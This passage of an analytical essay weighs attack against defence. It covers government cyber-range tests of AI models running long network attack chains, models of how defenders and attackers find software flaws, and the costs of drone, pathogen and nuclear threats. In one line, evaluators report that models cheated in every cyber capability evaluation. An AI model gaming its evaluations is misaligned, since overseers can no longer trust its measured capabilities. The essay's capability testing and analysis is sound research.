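Long attack chains have also protected defenders because few people have the skill and patience to complete them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether AI models can complete such chains in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses for the model to find. The best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network with four subnets and about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the full attack at 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could break in.

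In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six times in ten and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three times in ten. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before.

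By July, four models had finished The Last Ones, the most reliable of them in seven of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI, the American government's center for AI standards. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI planned to release for anyone to download, finished once in ten attempts. With so few attempts per model, a difference between three and six successes could easily be luck, but the overall improvement since the spring is harder to explain that way.

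If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, then by the s^k formula a model that finishes once in ten attempts would pass each step about 93 percent of the time, and one that finishes seven times in ten would pass each about 99 percent of the time. On a long chain, then, a fairly small gain in per-step reliability separates a model that rarely finishes from one that usually does.

The steps are probably not equally hard. If they were, Kimi K3 would have stopped after about 12 steps on average, but it reached step 17, which suggests that its failures cluster at a few hard steps later in the chain. AISI found that another downloadable model, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell from the results whether such stalls come from too little hacking skill or from trouble sustaining a long plan.

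To pass a step against real defenders, an attacker must be able to carry it out and must not be stopped. The Last Ones tests only the ability to carry out the steps. It has no active defenders or defensive tools, it contains a planted path, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. A model that fails a step can retry until it uses up its computing allowance. The results are therefore strong evidence that AI models can complete long chains, but they don't test the reversed slogan, which is about getting caught. If defenders had a 5 percent chance of stopping the intruder at each of the 32 steps, a model that now finishes 70 percent of the time would finish only about 14 percent of the time.

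Models may also have reached some of their scores by cheating. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so it matters how a model finished a range as well as whether it did.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduced "Zero Energy", a range that, unlike AISI's earlier ranges, had no planted attack path. Its designers tried to leave no route to compromise, and it took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of a fictional company's network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, in the Hindustan Times, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion,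 while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the commercial evaluator Irregular, the average success rate on end-to-end attack scenarios also rose, from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

Zero Energy is a harder test of layered defense than The Last Ones, because its layers were meant to hold. The result suggests that a capable model can find holes that the designers didn't know about in several of them. But one layer was missing because the range's router was misconfigured, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, though they still had no login credentials. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review the security design, so the mistake is also a small example of a hole surviving careful work.

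Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse and some of Windows' own protections, and the network was small, with no real users. Zero Energy ran automated protection software on its machines, which The Last Ones lacked, but it had no security team, and neither humans nor AI systems responded to incidents. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove a model could evade a capable security team. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because better tools, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve them.

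The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so money would do little to limit the number of attempts. The risk of being detected might limit it much more, which is why RAND wants future tests to include active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, although such tests are much more complex and expensive. According to Mathur, AISI also plans to start some runs of the next Zero Energy from outside the network, which would restore some of the early steps that its published results leave out.

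## How coverage of the attack surface changes as both sides spend more

The designers of Zero Energy spent five months trying to leave no way in, yet two AI models found a way in on every run they completed. Defenders can search harder for flaws before an attacker finds them, but attackers can search harder too. Whether the defender gains when both do so depends on how many flaws there are and what share of them each side has already found.

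### A part-time attacker against ten million hours of testing

In his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, the computer scientist Ross Anderson illustrated a pessimistic view with an example of two people searching the same software for flaws. Paddy works for the IRA and wants to break into a British Army computer that holds a list of informers in Belfast. Brian works for the army and has to find the flaws before Paddy does. Paddy has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which give him the equivalent of 10 million hours a year.

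The software has a million bugs, and any particular bug takes a billion hours of testing to find, on average. A tester who doesn't mind which bug he finds will therefore come across one about every 1,000 hours. Paddy finds his first in a year. Brian finds about 10,000 in that time, but these are only 1 percent of the total, so there is a 99 percent chance that Paddy's bug isn't among them. (Anderson's paper gives Brian 100,000 bugs and a 10 percent chance of having found Paddy's, which is ten times what its own rates imply. Brian probably misses the bug in either case.)

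Brian, the defender, has a harder task than Paddy, the attacker, because Paddy can use any bug, while Brian has to find the specific one Paddy found without knowing which it is. To have a 50% chance of finding Paddy's first bug, Brian would need almost 700 million hours, or 69 years at his current pace. Paddy would find dozens more bugs in that time.

Anderson considers several ways the defender might overcome this disadvantage. If only 1 percent of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs 100 times as much testing to find a useful one, but he can recruit volunteers or trade with other groups, and their combined effort would still be only a hundredth of Brian's. A single fix might also remove many bugs, for instance if a new compiler (the program that translates source code into a form computers can run) prevents a common type of mistake. Or the designers could make the security-critical part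 of the system small enough for testers to find all its bugs.

Shrinking the critical part of the code could change the result completely. Suppose this part is a thousandth of the total and contains 1,000 bugs. If Brian spends the same number of hours as before, all on this part, and focusing there makes each bug a thousand times quicker to find, the chance that any bug remains after one year is only about 4 percent. Anderson doubted that software companies would build systems this way, because a small secure core makes work harder for the outside developers whose applications help to sell the system.

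### A model with a limited number of flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe use a contest success function to model what happens between these two extremes. They measure success by the number of zero-days the attacker can expect to acquire, and they treat everyone with an interest in patching the software as a single defender. For simplicity, they assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that each unit of effort finds one flaw until none are left.

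Let N be the number of flaws. An attacker who invests A finds A of them, or all N if A is larger than N, which we can write as min(N, A). The defender likewise finds min(N, D), so the share of flaws that the defender misses is (N − min(N, D)) / N. Because the discoveries are unrelated, the defender misses the same share of the attacker's flaws as of all the others. The expected number of zero-days is therefore

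E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides raise their effort from 1 to 5, each finds five times as many flaws, but the defender is worse off because half of the flaws the attacker finds are unknown to the defender. Beyond that point, the defender's additional discoveries eliminate more zero-days than the attacker's add. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

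The other measure of the balance, ratio-for-success, rises and falls in the same way. An attacker needs to invest only 2 to expect one zero-day against a defender who invests 5, but 10 against a defender who invests 9. Once the defender invests 10, no amount is enough. The attacker's advantage in this form of conflict therefore depends on how much the defender spends, even though the roles and rules stay the same.

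Brian and Paddy are at the very beginning of this curve. If there are a million flaws and Brian finds 10,000 while Paddy finds one, the formula gives Paddy an expected 0.99 zero-days. Brian would have to find far more to reach the other end, and with so many flaws, even a high percentage may not be enough. If both sides found 99.9 percent of them, the attacker could still expect 999 zero-days. If Paddy still found only one flaw a year, the same coverage by Brian would leave Paddy an expected 0.001. The defender therefore has to find a larger share of the flaws when the attacker searches harder.

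The assumption that each unit of effort finds a new flaw also makes defense look easier than it is. In Anderson's version, testers keep finding bugs they already know about. With this kind of search in the ten-flaw model, an effort of 10 on each side leaves the attacker with 2.3 expected zero-days instead of none, and each side's effort would have to reach about 46 to bring that number down to 0.1. The curve still rises and then falls, which fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding that diminishing returns do not remove the pattern, but the defender needs much more effort to reach the end of it.

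### Troops along a front

The same pattern appears in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion, in which the attacker tries to get as many troops as possible through a defended line. The attacker can strike at any of N points, and the defender can't tell which. To break through at a point, the attacker needs more than B times the defender's force there. Garfinkel and Dafoe set B at 2 for their illustration, below the usual 3:1 rule. Neither side can usefully place a force larger than M at one point, because crowded troops get in one another's way and are an easy target for artillery.

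The defender's best reply to uncertainty is to spread its forces evenly, with D/N at each point. The attacker does best by filling as many points as possible to the maximum. At each point it breaks through, it loses B times the defending force and sends the rest onward. As long as A is a whole multiple of M, the force that gets through is

E[S] = (A/M) × (M − B × D/N)

and when the second bracket is zero or less, nothing gets through. With ten points, B at 2 and M at 1, equal forces give these results:

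| Force on each side | Points attacked | Defending force at each point | Force that gets through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The defender stops the invasion with a force of 5, even though it could usefully place up to 10 along the front. An attacker can put no more than 1 at any point and needs more than a 2:1 advantage, so half the maximum is enough to hold each point, even against a total attacking force of 10. A defender searching for software flaws, by contrast, must find all ten, because partly finding a flaw is useless.

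The idea that a front needs a certain density of troops predates the model. Garfinkel and Dafoe trace it to the military writer Basil Liddell Hart, who argued in 1960 that an attacker can concentrate on the gaps when the ratio of force to space is too low. A much more complex model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, also predicts that larger forces first help the attacker and then the defender.

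The Normandy landings of 1944 illustrate how an attacker's advantage can depend on the size of both forces. The Allies used deception to make the Germans spread their troops over many plausible landing sites, then concentrated their own on five beaches. Sword Beach became so congested that the Allies were probably near the limit of useful concentration. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that if both armies had been much larger, the Germans could have more comfortably defended every site they considered plausible. If both had been much smaller, the Allies might have landed too few troops to achieve anything. This thought experiment about one battle shows how the mechanism could work, but it can't confirm that the mechanism decided the outcome.

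### Gap exploitation and defensive saturation

In both models, the attacker benefits at first from gap exploitation, which means winning at points the defender has covered less well. Extra spending at this stage mostly gives the attacker more gaps to use. As spending continues to rise, the models reach defensive saturation, where the defender has covered so much of the attack surface that few gaps remain. This change can be abrupt. For example, an invader can walk around a wall that covers half a border, so completing the wall much more than doubles its value.

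Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern, though it may also arise without them:

- Local defense superiority: an attack on a fully covered point achieves almost nothing.
- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to have much better coverage than the defender somewhere, and to achieve something there.
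- Aggregative success: success at one point is worth something overall, and failure at every point means overall failure.

The last condition includes a mild version of the claim that an attacker needs only one success. It fits theft from an exposed server better than an attack that must pass several layers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) notes that flaws differ in value and that some well-known attacks needed several of them. Suppose an attacker needs any four zero-days, the number Stuxnet used. In the ten-flaw model, with an effort of 5 on each side, the level at which attackers do best, the attacker would have at least four of them only about one time in ten.

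Defensive saturation is harder to achieve in missile defense. Imagine a warship that relies on its own missiles to shoot down incoming ones. In a standard model that Garfinkel and Dafoe cite, each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its target, and each attacking missile that survives has a probability Q of hitting the ship. If the defender divides its interceptors equally among the attacking missiles, the expected number of hits is

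E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping a missile, and each missile that gets through has a 50 percent chance of hitting the ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors then produce one expected hit, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten. Firing two interceptors at each missile cuts the expected hits by four fifths at either scale, but they still grow tenfold when both sides fire ten times as much, so a larger exchange is worse for the ship at any fixed ratio of interceptors to missiles.

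This formula would no longer apply if the defender could launch enough interceptors to block every path to the ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible, because the interceptors would interfere with and destroy one another long before there were enough of them, and a ship can carry and launch only a limited number. They think saturation is more plausible for swarms of defensive drones, which could coordinate their movements, hover in place and engage several attackers in turn, but they consider even this far from certain.

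Higher spending on both sides therefore eventually favors defenders only if they can physically or technically fill the attack surface. Software seems to meet this condition because any given program has a finite number of flaws, but the number may be too large for this to matter in practice.

### Whether defenders find the flaws that attackers find

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* presents the strongest empirical challenge to the optimistic end of the curve. He reasoned that if researchers were depleting a program's supply of flaws, they should find fewer as the program aged. He tested this on the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a vulnerability database run by the American standards agency NIST.

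Rescorla first looked at four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, with 111 recorded flaws, and Solaris 2.5.1, with 106. None showed a statistically significant linear or exponential decline in discoveries. He then grouped 1,391 flaws from a wider set of programs by the year they entered the software. He examined the groups from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries. He also mentions flaws in OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote access, that were in the original code and survived several audits.

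When Rescorla pooled all the flaws, he did find a decline, although the way the data were collected exaggerated it. His fitted curve implies that half of the flaws are found within about 2.8 years, though his text gives 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another. Even on this estimate, the most favorable to defenders, a flaw that an attacker holds has only about a 22 percent chance of being found by someone else within a year.

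Rescorla acknowledges that the test has a serious weakness because he could not measure how hard people were searching. If researchers put in more effort as the remaining flaws became harder to find, the number of discoveries would hold steady even as the supply shrank. His data are therefore compatible with either slow depletion or none, but they make it hard to believe that defenders were close to finding all the flaws.

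Better evidence came from a private collection of data, obtained by RAND, on more than 200 zero-day exploits, the programs that use such flaws, dating from 2002 to 2016. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) estimated that an exploit and the flaw behind it survive for an average of 6.9 years after discovery. About a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. None of the characteristics they examined predicted which would last.

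After a year, outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7 percent of a given stockpile of zero-days. According to CyberScoop, the share was 0.87 percent after 90 days, the usual deadline researchers give software companies to fix a flaw, and 40 percent after 14 years. The yearly figure lies between the 1 percent that Anderson's rates imply for Brian in his invented example and the 10 percent printed in his paper. An attacker holding ten such flaws could expect to still have at least nine after a year.

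Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection is small and may be unrepresentative. It also notes that the figures measure how often flaws became public, while critics of government stockpiling mostly want to know how often a hostile intelligence service secretly finds the same flaw. The second limitation matters less for the models here, which concern how often people who want to fix software find an attacker's flaw. Public disclosure is a reasonable approximation of that.

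Both studies describe a time when people did most of the searching, and people differ in where they look. Even then, some researchers disputed that discoveries were independent. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004), a mailing-list thread about Rescorla's paper, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, the bugs he found were very much the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla answered that the question was open and needed more study. RAND's later figures supported Rescorla, at least for the kind of flaws that professionals keep secret.

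AI tools could increase the overlap between attackers' and defenders' discoveries, because similar models run on the same code may find many of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that a higher correlation between discoveries would favor the defender. In the ten-flaw model at an effort of 5, the attacker expects 2.5 zero-days. If half of the attacker's discoveries were certain to be among the defender's as well, and the rest overlapped only by chance, the attacker would expect 1.25. The defender loses this gain if the attacker has a better tool or uses the same tool in an unusual way.

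### New flaws and old patches

The number of flaws in a program stays constant only if nobody changes the program. Murphy and Stone point out that companies add features, suppliers update their code and new employees join, all of which can create new openings for attackers. Even a fix for one flaw can introduce another. They also cite Lohn, who expects AI to lead to more products, and more complex ones, for defenders to protect.

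Regular updates can keep a defender from ever reaching saturation. Suppose that updates at the start of each month add ten flaws, and that by the end of the month the defender finds and fixes half of all open flaws. The number of open flaws settles at 20 after each update and ten at the end of each month, no matter how many years the defender keeps working. If the defender finds and fixes 90 percent each month, the numbers fall to about 11 and one. Better searching helps a great deal, but at least ten flaws are always open after an update.

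The defender can avoid this by searching for bugs before release. Murphy and Stone give the example of Google, which used AI to find a bug in the database program SQLite that human reviewers had missed, and fixed it before the affected version came out. They think companies like Google could conceivably soon have teams of AI agents checking all the software they depend on in this way. Attackers would then have access only to code that defenders had already searched. This is probably the most realistic route to saturation for software that keeps changing, but it works only if the defender's search leaves little for a later attacker with a better model to find.

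Garfinkel and Dafoe also model a conflict as a single round in which both sides invest everything at once. They suspect that adding rounds would not usually change the pattern, but say they have not explored this in depth. In their models, a flaw that both sides find gives the attacker no advantage, even if the attacker found it months earlier. Ablon and Bogart report a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, so a few months would often be enough time to build one. If attackers can do lasting harm quickly, a defender may lose even if it eventually finds every flaw.

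A defender who finds a flaw must also get it fixed. In Anderson's example, Brian sends Microsoft so many bug reports that the company starts to discard them unread. Once a company publishes a fix, its customers still have to install it. Rescorla notes that many machines remained vulnerable months after a flaw was announced, and that attackers could learn from the announcement where to look. If a defender found all ten flaws but only half of the affected machines received the patches, the attacker would have no zero-days under the model but could still break into the unpatched half.

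For this reason, Rescorla doubted that finding and publishing flaws reduced break-ins at all. His argument weakens if patches reach most machines quickly, and he recommended putting more effort into making that happen. Expected zero-days is therefore a good measure of S when the target always installs its updates, but for most other targets it overstates the defender's safety.

### Defenders who do not spend more

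So far, both sides have increased their spending together, but Murphy and Stone argue that many organizations won't. They call these trailing-edge organizations, which rely on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install updates. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. Companies like these tend to spend more only after a successful attack.

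In the flaw-discovery model, much depends on the defender keeping up. If both sides start at an effort of 1 and only the attacker increases to 5, the attacker's expected zero-days rise from 0.9 to 4.5, and at an effort of 10 they reach 9. They never start to fall, because the defender never gets near saturation. Murphy and Stone think neglecting security has often been a defensible bet for organizations, since skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. They expect AI to make attacks on such organizations worthwhile.

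This is mostly a difference in D, and swapping the two sides' budgets would remove much of it. The vulnerability of trailing-edge organizations is therefore only weak evidence that attackers hold a structural advantage.

Yet defenders spend so little partly because of the incentives their situation creates, which are the main subject of Anderson's paper. Banks suffered much less fraud in the United States, where they had to prove that a customer's claim of cash-machine fraud was wrong, than in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, where the burden of proof was on the customer. The American banks spent less on security, but they spent it more effectively. While an attacker normally keeps what it gains from an attack, a company that leaks its customers' data often bears only part of the loss, so it has less reason to prevent leaks.

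Incentives also affect who counts as a defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe add together the efforts of everyone who wants to patch a program, which should give defenders an advantage over attackers who work separately. But Anderson imagines the head of an American intelligence agency whose staff have found a flaw in Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping it secret would allow operations against 500 million Europeans and Japanese. If the agency keeps it secret, some of the country's best flaw-finders add to the attackers' efforts instead of the defenders'.

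### Telling saturation from more discovery

Better tools for finding flaws have the same effect as more investment by both sides, since each hour of work finds more. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) cite the security specialist Bruce Schneier's view that such tools will eventually make it possible to find and fix every flaw in a piece of software. They warn that attackers may benefit most before then. In their longer article they leave the short-term effect open, because the greater overlap between automated searches could offset the attackers' early gains.

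Even a large number of discoveries doesn't show which part of the curve we are on unless we can estimate how many flaws remain. In the flaw-discovery model, a defender who has found 500 flaws may have found half of them or one in two thousand. The number of fixes is more useful because it shows how many discoveries have protected anyone, but it has the same limitation.

Researchers can estimate how many flaws a program has by comparing independent searches, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many turn up in the next catch. Suppose two teams each find 100 flaws. If 50 are the same, the program probably has about 200, of which the teams have found 150. If only two are the same, the total is probably closer to 5,000, of which the teams have found 198. Similar AI models might find the same flaws and miss the same ones, which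 would make saturation look closer than it is.

Zero Energy provides a small piece of evidence on this. The designers' coverage looked sufficient against GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded, but it was insufficient against that model's successors, so how complete the coverage seemed depended on which model attacked the network. The result shows that attackers with newer models found more, but it does not show that defenders with the same models would fall short. AISI could test this by letting the models search the range on the defenders' behalf, repairing what they find, and then checking whether a fresh set of attackers still gets in.

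## The claim that attacks are cheaper than defenses

The median successful attack on Zero Energy by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, while the network's designers had worked for five months to keep attackers out. People who say that attacks are cheaper than defenses often have a comparison like this in mind. But the $168 covers only a single run, not what OpenAI spent on developing the model, whereas the designers' work was meant to stop every attacker, however often they tried.

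### Four claims behind one slogan

The slogan can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence:

1. An attack costs less to develop than its countermeasure. To show this, we need both sides' costs before first use, such as the work of finding a flaw and building an exploit, compared with the work of writing and testing a patch.
2. One more attack costs less than stopping it. This requires the extra cost on each side, including the cost of attempts that fail.
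3. Attackers spend less in total. This requires complete budgets that separate spending on attack from spending on defense.
4. Destroying something costs less than protecting it. This requires the price of destruction and the price of the cheapest adequate protection, which may be far below the value of the thing protected.

Total spending is the weakest evidence of a structural advantage. Lohn notes that some people take higher spending on defense as a sign that the balance favors offense. But households spend more on locks than burglars spend on crowbars, partly because there are more households than burglars. Totals are also hard to interpret. El Cronista's *A $4 million missile to stop a $35,000 drone* gives the Pentagon's estimate that the 2026 war with Iran had cost it at least $47.1 billion by mid-October. That figure isn't the price of defense, because the war began with American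 and Israeli strikes on Iran.

Destruction is often cheap, since one match can burn down a house. But protecting a house doesn't have to cost as much as the house itself, because few people want to burn it down and many of those who do are afraid of prison.

Military planners have paid most attention to the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the attacker's cost of one more attack with the defender's cost of stopping it. Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, turned this comparison into a test in a 1985 speech about the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. He said a defense must be cheaper at the margin, meaning that adding to it must cost less than adding enough missiles to overcome the addition. Otherwise the Soviet Union could answer each new interceptor with a cheaper missile.

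A defense can have an expensive radar network and still pass Nitze's test if each additional interception is cheap. The Strategic Defense Initiative never produced such a defense. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that an impermeable defense proved unfeasible despite heavy investment.

### Cheap drones against interceptor missiles

The best-known current example is the Shahed, an Iranian attack drone that Russia also builds. El Cronista reports that a Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000 and a Patriot interceptor missile costs roughly $4 million. The cost-exchange ratio of attacker to defender is therefore between 1:80 and 1:200.

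In the first days of the Iran war, the United Arab Emirates intercepted more than 92 percent of the missiles and drones fired at it, according to Middle East Eye. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center called the rate "extraordinary" but warned that the cost was enormous. IBTimes UK's *$20K Drones Vs. $4M Patriot Missiles* reports her estimate that the Emirates spent $20 to $28 for every dollar Iran spent on drones. This is well below the $80 to $200 that the price of a Patriot implies, probably because Gulf defenders also used cheaper weapons. Some fighter jets fired guided rockets that cost $20,000 to $30,000 each, about the price of a Shahed drone.

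The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026) calls the Shahed drone's effectiveness "structural". It argues that defenders who shoot down most of the drones are still at a disadvantage when they spend 10 to 100 times as much per drone as the attacker does.

Ukraine's experience casts doubt on whether the attacker's cost advantage is structural. According to Delo.ua's *Реактивні "Шахеди" змінюють ціну захисту* (2026), a missile that Ukraine's Western-supplied launchers could fire cost about $960,000 in 2022, but by 2025 Ukraine was buying interceptor drones for about $2,500. Just Security reports that such drones made 70 percent of the Shahed interceptions in the Kyiv region in February 2026. Makers of expensive missiles have also responded. Lockheed Martin, for example, introduced a cheaper Patriot interceptor in July (Sampson, 2026, *Lockheed Martin announces cheaper Patriot interceptor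 missile*).

The price of an interceptor drone understates the cost of defense, because some interceptors miss and crews need radar. Delo.ua's *Дешевий дрон не означає дешеве збиття* illustrates this with a unit that fires 200 interceptors at $10,000 each to shoot down 100 drones, and spends another $400,000 on detection, crews and maintenance. Each successful interception costs $24,000. With $2,500 interceptors, and the same success rate and other costs, it would cost $9,000. A $35,000 Shahed would cost almost four times as much, so the defense would pass Nitze's test.

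Russia responded with a faster, jet-powered Shahed. In October 2026, according to Delo.ua, Ukraine stopped 89 percent of ordinary Shaheds but only 66 percent of the jet-powered ones, so a jet drone was about three times as likely to get through. If an ordinary Shahed costs $35,000, Russia spends less per drone that gets through by using the jet version, as long as each one costs less than about $108,000.

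The roles of attacker and defender affect these prices in both directions. A basic Shahed flies to fixed coordinates and needs no camera, whereas an interceptor has to find a moving target. But the Shahed must carry a warhead for hundreds of kilometers, while the interceptor needs only enough range to meet it. The large swings in the ratio since 2022 came mostly from what each side had learned to build.

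### When an interception is worth its price

Even a terrible cost-exchange ratio doesn't show that the defender should hold fire. If an interceptor always works, using it pays when

C < p × V

where C is the cost of the interception, p is the chance that the drone would otherwise hit, and V is the loss from a hit. With a $4 million missile and a 10 percent chance of a hit, the target must be worth more than $40 million. If half of the incoming drones are harmless decoys that the defender can't recognize, the average chance of a hit halves and the target must be worth $80 million.

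Some targets are worth much more than that. An Iranian drone struck an American early-warning radar in Qatar, a type of system that costs up to $1 billion, according to Re: Russia. Firing a Patriot at the drone would have been worth the price if the drone had a 0.4 percent chance of destroying the radar.

Peter Mitchell, an American air defense officer, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that the cost of an interceptor should be compared with the loss it prevents. In October 2024 Iran fired 200 ballistic missiles at Israel in one night. If 10 percent had reached cities, 20 large warheads would have exploded in crowded places, and no cheap weapon could have stopped them. Mitchell agrees that firing Patriots at very cheap drones is unsustainable.

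He is right about the decision to fire a single shot, but a defender can make every such decision correctly and still lose a long campaign. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 drones at $35,000 each, and each would certainly destroy something worth $10 million. Intercepting them with Patriots costs $4 billion and saves $10 billion, so every shot is worth its cost. But the attacker has spent only $35 million and can repeat the attack next month. Nitze's criterion is useful here because it takes into account what happens when the attacker expands the attack.

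The price of a missile can also be much lower than its real cost to the defender. Lockheed Martin made about 600 of the latest Patriot interceptors in all of 2025, according to IBTimes UK. *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that the Emirates alone detected 1,422 drones and 246 missiles in the first eight days of March 2026. It concludes that Iran used the drones partly to make defenders use up their interceptors. If a Patriot fired at a drone today would have prevented $100 million of damage from a ballistic missile tomorrow, then C is $100 million.

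Whether the attacker can outlast the defender depends on their budgets as well as the cost ratio. At Grieco's upper estimate of $28 spent on defense for every dollar spent on attack, a defender with 30 times the attacker's budget would outlast it, while one with ten times the budget would run out of money first. Unlike the Gulf states, Ukraine is poorer than its attacker. According to Just Security, Ukraine spends about 40 percent of its economic output on its military, compared with 7.5 percent for Russia, but Ukraine still spends less than half as much in total. It therefore needs interceptions that cost less than half as much as the attacks.

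### A pathogen against detection, vaccines and protective equipment

Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have a strong advantage in biology, mainly because developing a cure or vaccine takes longer than creating and releasing a new pathogen, which multiplies in the meantime. Even the fastest vaccine development in history took most of a year. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and in December Britain authorized the first vaccine to have passed a large trial. By then, countries had reported about 1.5 million deaths.

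If cases double every week, an outbreak grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks. If defenders detect it two weeks earlier, they start with a quarter as many cases. Stockpiled protective equipment can slow the spread from the first day, even if nobody has identified the pathogen. A vaccine can protect each person better but usually arrives last.

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) note in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, which limits misuse, whereas starting to use an AI hacking agent costs very little. Biology is therefore poor support for the claim that attacks are always cheap to develop, but it supports the claim about marginal costs much better, because a contagious pathogen spreads at no further cost to the attacker, while the defender has to pay for every dose.

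Some invented but plausible figures illustrate how large the gap could be. Suppose an attacker spends $1 million, and the defender vaccinates 300 million people with two doses at $20 each. The vaccine costs $12 billion, which is 12,000 times what the attacker spent. But if the pandemic would otherwise cause $5 trillion in losses, the vaccine pays for itself by preventing a quarter of one percent of them.

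Protective equipment is harder to justify in one respect, because the defender must buy it before knowing whether an attack will come. Reusable respirators for 20 million essential workers would cost $600 million at $30 each. If the chance of such a pandemic is 1 percent a year and the respirators would prevent a tenth of the losses, they would save an average of $5 billion a year.

Respirators may pass Nitze's test. The same respirator can protect against many pathogens, so an attacker who develops a second pathogen pays again, while the defender pays little beyond storage and replacement parts. A vaccine made for the first pathogen, however, may be useless against the second. The cost-exchange ratio in biology therefore depends on how many different threats one defense covers.

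### What extreme cheapness would imply

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make, a thought experiment known as "easy nukes" that Nielsen (2023) discusses in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom thinks the consequences would have been horrendous and that humanity was lucky. Scientists in the 1930s could not have known in advance that a bomb would require a huge industrial effort.

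Very cheap attacks are dangerous mainly because more people can carry them out. Suppose that anyone in a country of 300 million people could afford to build a bomb and that one person in ten million tried each year. That makes 30 attempts a year. If the police stopped 99 percent of them, the chance of at least one explosion within ten years would still be 95 percent. To reduce that chance to 10 percent, the police could miss only about one attempt in 2,800. But if only one in 300 people could afford a bomb, there would be about one attempt in ten years, and the same police would have a 1 percent chance of missing it.

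Making each attempt cheaper to stop would make the first of these situations safe only if it also made failures to stop an attempt extremely rare. Bostrom concludes that such a technology would be extremely likely to devastate civilization unless the world had much stronger preventive policing or global governance, or the range of human motives had changed. He assumes that a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them, so threats of punishment would not stop everyone.

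Nuclear weapons are expensive to develop, but additional destructive power is cheap. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion, while Nielsen estimates that one American hydrogen bomb cost about $8,000 per kiloton of explosive power in 2023 dollars. Ted Taylor, who designed nuclear weapons for the United States, thought anyone who had the plutonium would find a crude bomb alarmingly simple to build. But plutonium is hard to make, and governments control it under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Defenders can make an attack more expensive by controlling this one scarce ingredient, even if they could never afford to protect every city.

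The thought experiment can't tell us whether an equally destructive but easy technology exists. Nielsen regards that as an open question.

### Why defense has to be reliable

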